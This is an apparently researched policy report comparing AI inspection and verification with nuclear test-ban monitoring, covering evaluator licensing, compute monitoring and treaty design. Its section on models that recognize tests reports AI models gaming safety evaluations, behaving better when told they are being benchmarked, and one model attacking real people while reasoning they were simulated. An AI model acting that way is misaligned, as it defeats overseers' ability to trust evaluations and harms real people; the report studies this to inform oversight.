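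Licensing evaluators would do little good if companies could still choose which result to submit. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If the regulator assigns one of them, a model with that capability has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the company can try all five in private and submit the most favourable result, the chance rises to 67 percent, assuming the evaluators' mistakes are independent. Licensing all five would not change either figure. Requiring evaluators to send every result to the regulator would remove most of the company's advantage.

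It is also hard to decide what a licence applicant should have to know. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods for modelling risk, but that experts don't agree on what those are. A licence that prescribed today's methods could shut out people with better ones. Regulators could more safely begin with requirements on security and conflicts of interest. METR already sorts what it learns from companies into six levels of confidentiality but still had two security incidents in 2026. It believes that nobody obtained sensitive information.

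An administration with the power to license evaluators could decline to renew the licence of one whose findings it disliked, much as EPA administrators have replaced their scientific advisers. Fixed terms and a right of appeal would make that harder.

If strict rules on conflicts of interest barred licensed evaluators from accepting anything of value from the companies they examined, METR would have to give up its free use of those companies' models. Someone else would then have to provide the $400,000 for an investigation like the one at OpenAI, and a government that wanted independent evaluators would probably have to pay for the computing as well as the people.

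## Does AI differ too much from the precedents?

Most proposals for inspecting AI borrow from the control of nuclear weapons, and many critics think the two technologies have too little in common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often concede that AI is software, that private companies lead its development, that it changes unusually fast, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on the danger. Hatz concludes that the comparison can still help, because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. But the review excludes works that make no recommendations for AI, so it probably under-represents people who think the comparison is worthless.

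### Something to inspect

The physicist Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, considers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, a poor precedent for AI. A bomb programme needs large plants and rare materials that inspectors can visit, weigh or detect from a distance. Biological weapons leave fewer traces, but companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin thinks AI offers nothing comparable to inspect or screen. From outside, a rented cluster of chips training a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) looks the same as one forecasting the weather, and anyone who has the finished model can copy it in seconds.

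The largest computing sites are easy to see, though. *Huawei Horinger*, a page the research group Epoch AI updated on 6 November 2026, follows a data center in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when the land was being cleared. The analysts judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because satellite images showed the coloured streaks that moving fans leave. One of the site's three zones lacked the cooling that AI chips need.

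They estimate that the site now has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Analysts make such comparisons by dividing a chip's peak number of low-precision operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The estimate depends on which Huawei chips are installed and on a report that about 76 percent of the area's racks are occupied. If every rack were full, the site would have the equivalent of about 107,000 H100s.

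A training cluster could be far smaller than Koonin's. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, so training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 2,000 chips could finish in three months while drawing about 3 megawatts, and a cluster that size would be hard to pick out among ordinary data centers. Monitors of AI would therefore have a detection threshold, as seismologists do, and governments would have to decide whether training runs below it matter.

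Even at Horinger, the images show how much computing the site can do but not what the computing is for. Mauricio Baker, whose work Hatz covers, argued in 2023 that verifying limits on AI could become about as manageable as verifying limits on nuclear arms if governments concentrated on chips. Other researchers in the review favour chip controls but acknowledge that chips give off no radiation to detect and that people can use a released model without repeating its training.

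### A measure that loses its value

Governments would monitor computing power because they cannot observe danger directly, but the relationship between computing power and danger keeps changing. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that better algorithms can produce the same ability from a smaller training run. Some models also become more capable, without any new training, when they spend longer reasoning about each answer.

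Seismologists also had to correct their estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields, but the correction lasted because the rock under Semipalatinsk stayed the same. If algorithms halve the computing needed for a given AI ability every year, a training run that now uses all of a 100-megawatt site for 40 days would need only about 3 megawatts for the same time in five years. A government could keep lowering its reporting threshold, but it would eventually have to detect runs as small as one on 2,000 chips.

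Daley therefore defends computing power only as a near-term warning sign. It can still be useful if a large training run leads to a test rather than a penalty. A threshold that is too low would then lead to some unnecessary tests, whereas a treaty banning every run above the threshold would also ban harmless ones.

### Companies hold the evidence

The Soviet Union could keep American seismologists out of Semipalatinsk, but seismic waves from its nuclear tests still crossed its border. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep nearly everything about an unreleased model secret. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the British AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. The institute was able to test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before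 its release only because Anthropic allowed it to.

This objection concerns law more than technology. Congress dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s by giving the government power to demand oil companies' figures. Koonin doubts that anyone can control AI worldwide, but would still require leading developers in the United States to record their models' capabilities, test results and incidents, and to let a government body read the records in confidence.

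He likens this to bank supervision but sees a weakness in the comparison. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives its supervisor power over it. An AI company could move abroad or publish its model. Moving would be slow, since Epoch AI found that Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of construction to full operation. Publishing a model is much faster, and no supervisor could reverse it.

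The companies also employ many of the people who could inspect them. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could afford to close much of that gap. The international chemical weapons inspectorate has about 100 inspectors. Paying that many AI inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than the test-ban organization's 2025 budget of $139 million.

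### Twenty years of preparation

The Group of Scientific Experts spent about two decades designing the test-ban network, and AI governance cannot wait that long. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

AI testers would avoid some of the delays that the seismologists faced. The seismologists needed explosions of known size, stations on several continents and the end of the Cold War. Testers with a copy of a model can run thousands of trials in a day and repeat them on the next model. Daley proposes short rounds of joint trials, perhaps unofficial at first, in which AI laboratories, chip makers, cloud companies and independent scientists would find out what a monitoring method can detect, what secrets it reveals and how quickly it gives warning.

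Monitoring would also have to be fast. If all of Horinger's chips worked together at the rate assumed above, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days. If the operator sent records once a month and inspectors took two weeks to respond, the inspectors could arrive eight days after the run ended, when someone might already have copied the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue throughout a run.

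Earning trust takes longer than developing a test. The Health Effects Institute had years to earn it before the dispute over the Harvard data, which is a reason to begin joint trials before anyone needs the results.

### Models that recognize a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, whereas an earthquake does the same thing whether or not a seismometer is nearby. When the British institute tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, in 96 percent of runs the model considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on findings the institute published on 2 December. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models' awareness of tests had risen within months from almost none to nearly the level of American models.

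A model that considers whether it is being tested does not necessarily act on that thought. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal states, and it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts. But Cheema (2026) writes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company said little about how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

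*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more direct check on another Anthropic model. In a task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same statement made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 versus 53 percent). Peralice called the comparison very tentative because it used a single task and took only a couple of days.

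If dangerous models can often recognize a test, passing it means much less. Suppose officials think a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and suppose safe models always pass the test while dangerous ones pass 10 percent of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of danger to about 1 percent. If dangerous models recognize the test and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 9 percent. Repeating the test 300 times would not help much if the model recognizes it every time.

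Bad behaviour in a test is still informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the British institute that July, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. When the researchers recreated the test, the model often reasoned without valid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

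Regulators have dealt before with machines that recognize tests. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. Evaluators could similarly compare a model's test results with records of its ordinary use, but they would have to protect users' privacy, and many of the most serious dangers should never appear in ordinary use. Another difference is that a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers designed their software to do so.

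### How better monitoring can prevent agreement

Daley mainly argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a certain size and to ban undeclared ones. AI companies and cloud providers would keep records that are hard to alter undetected. A joint technical staff would compare the records with lists of chips and request access to a site if something did not match.

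To check the size of a run, the staff might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily the operator uses them. A rival could use the same data to work out how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, or which sites do military work. Each government would therefore want to disclose less, which would leave the other less sure that nobody was cheating. Domestic opponents could cite that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which would expose even more secrets.

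A technical advance could ruin a workable deal, as a simplified example shows. Two countries each insist on an 80 percent chance of catching an undeclared training run but refuse to reveal their laboratories' schedules of experiments. Weekly totals of chip use give that chance without revealing the schedules, so both countries accept them. Then new software raises the chance to 90 percent but can also reconstruct the schedules from the weekly totals. The countries will now release only monthly totals, which give a 60 percent chance even with the new software, so the deal collapses.

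Daley writes that a "technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement", but such a monitor can also widen that space. If the new software had found 80 percent of undeclared runs from monthly totals, the countries could have kept the deal while disclosing less than before. Fears of spying can also ease, as they did before the Soviet Union let American scientists work around Semipalatinsk in 1986.

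Daley wants engineers to design monitoring that shows whether a country is complying without revealing its secrets, and that lets that country check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a hostile government. The proposal also assumes that both countries want warning of each other's progress. A country that expected a lasting advantage from its lead would have little reason to take part.

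### Alarms and inventories

In a proposal published by Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues ask how inspectors would enforce an AI treaty, leaving aside whether governments would sign one. They used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47 percent of the time, and those inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries inspecting each other did. These figures show what governments agreed to, but not which methods caught cheating.

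One proposal is a global network that would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, and send inspectors to sites where something looked unusual. Certain anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another. Its proponents argue that governments have tended not to request inspections of countries with powerful allies. Under the test-ban treaty, the treaty's council would also have to approve each request.

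An automatic trigger would also produce false alarms. If the network checked 1,000 sites every week and wrongly raised an alarm in 0.1 percent of checks, it would order 52 needless inspections a year. If it could carry out only 20, someone would have to choose among them, and governments would try to influence the choice. Still, governments might agree on a trigger more easily before they knew whose sites it would flag.

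*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) considers which parts of the IAEA's work might suit AI, without arguing for or against a similar agency. It assesses 24 of the IAEA's verification tools for technical, institutional and political feasibility, and for how soon anyone could adapt them. A database of public information scores high because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own database collects new material twice a day, and analysts review it. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium score. Compulsory lists of the hardware at each data center score low because no international body has the authority to demand them.

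Those lists could be more useful than either of the easier tools for finding a hidden training run. If a site had 80,000 chips in January, received 30,000 during the year and retired 5,000, it should have 105,000 in December. If inspectors found only 98,000, someone could use the missing 7,000 to complete a run of 10^25 operations elsewhere in about six weeks. The IAEA does similar accounting for nuclear material, and the main obstacle to doing it for chips is political.

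Koonin prefers narrow agreements, such as bans on using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the control systems of nuclear weapons. More governments might support these bans than a general limit on AI, but compliance would be harder to verify than with a rule about large training runs because, as Koonin himself says, dangerous and harmless AI work look alike from outside. His most convincing model for such agreements, the screening of DNA orders, is verifiable because it checks a physical product rather than an AI system.

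### Which lessons depend on physics

Many of the institutions that AI governance could learn from never had a distinctive physical signal to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts jobs by asking employers, and the EPA's advisers review other people's studies. For AI, a government could adopt a release calendar, a final review by people who did not choose the study, a limit on dismissals and a legal duty to answer questions. These measures depend on law and incentives, so the government would not first need to find a physical sign of a dangerous model.

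The lessons of the test-ban network depend much more on physics:

| What the network makes possible | Why it works for nuclear tests | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a country without its consent | Seismic waves cross borders | Possible only for large computing sites |
| Corrections that last | The rock at a test site hardly changes | Better algorithms make old corrections obsolete |
| Confidence when nothing appears above the detection threshold | Explosions do not react to seismometers | Weaker if models recognize tests |
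| Leaving the verdict to governments | Several countries can record the same event | Possible only if several countries' experts have access |

The CTBTO can leave verdicts to governments partly because instruments in other countries can detect an explosion. Russian stations stopped sending data after the 2019 explosion at Nyonoksa, but instruments in Norway had already recorded it, so other governments still had evidence to judge. If only one outside institute has access to an unreleased AI model, other governments can't repeat its tests. An international AI body that wanted to leave the verdict to governments would have to give experts from several countries access to the same models, or at least to the same test records.
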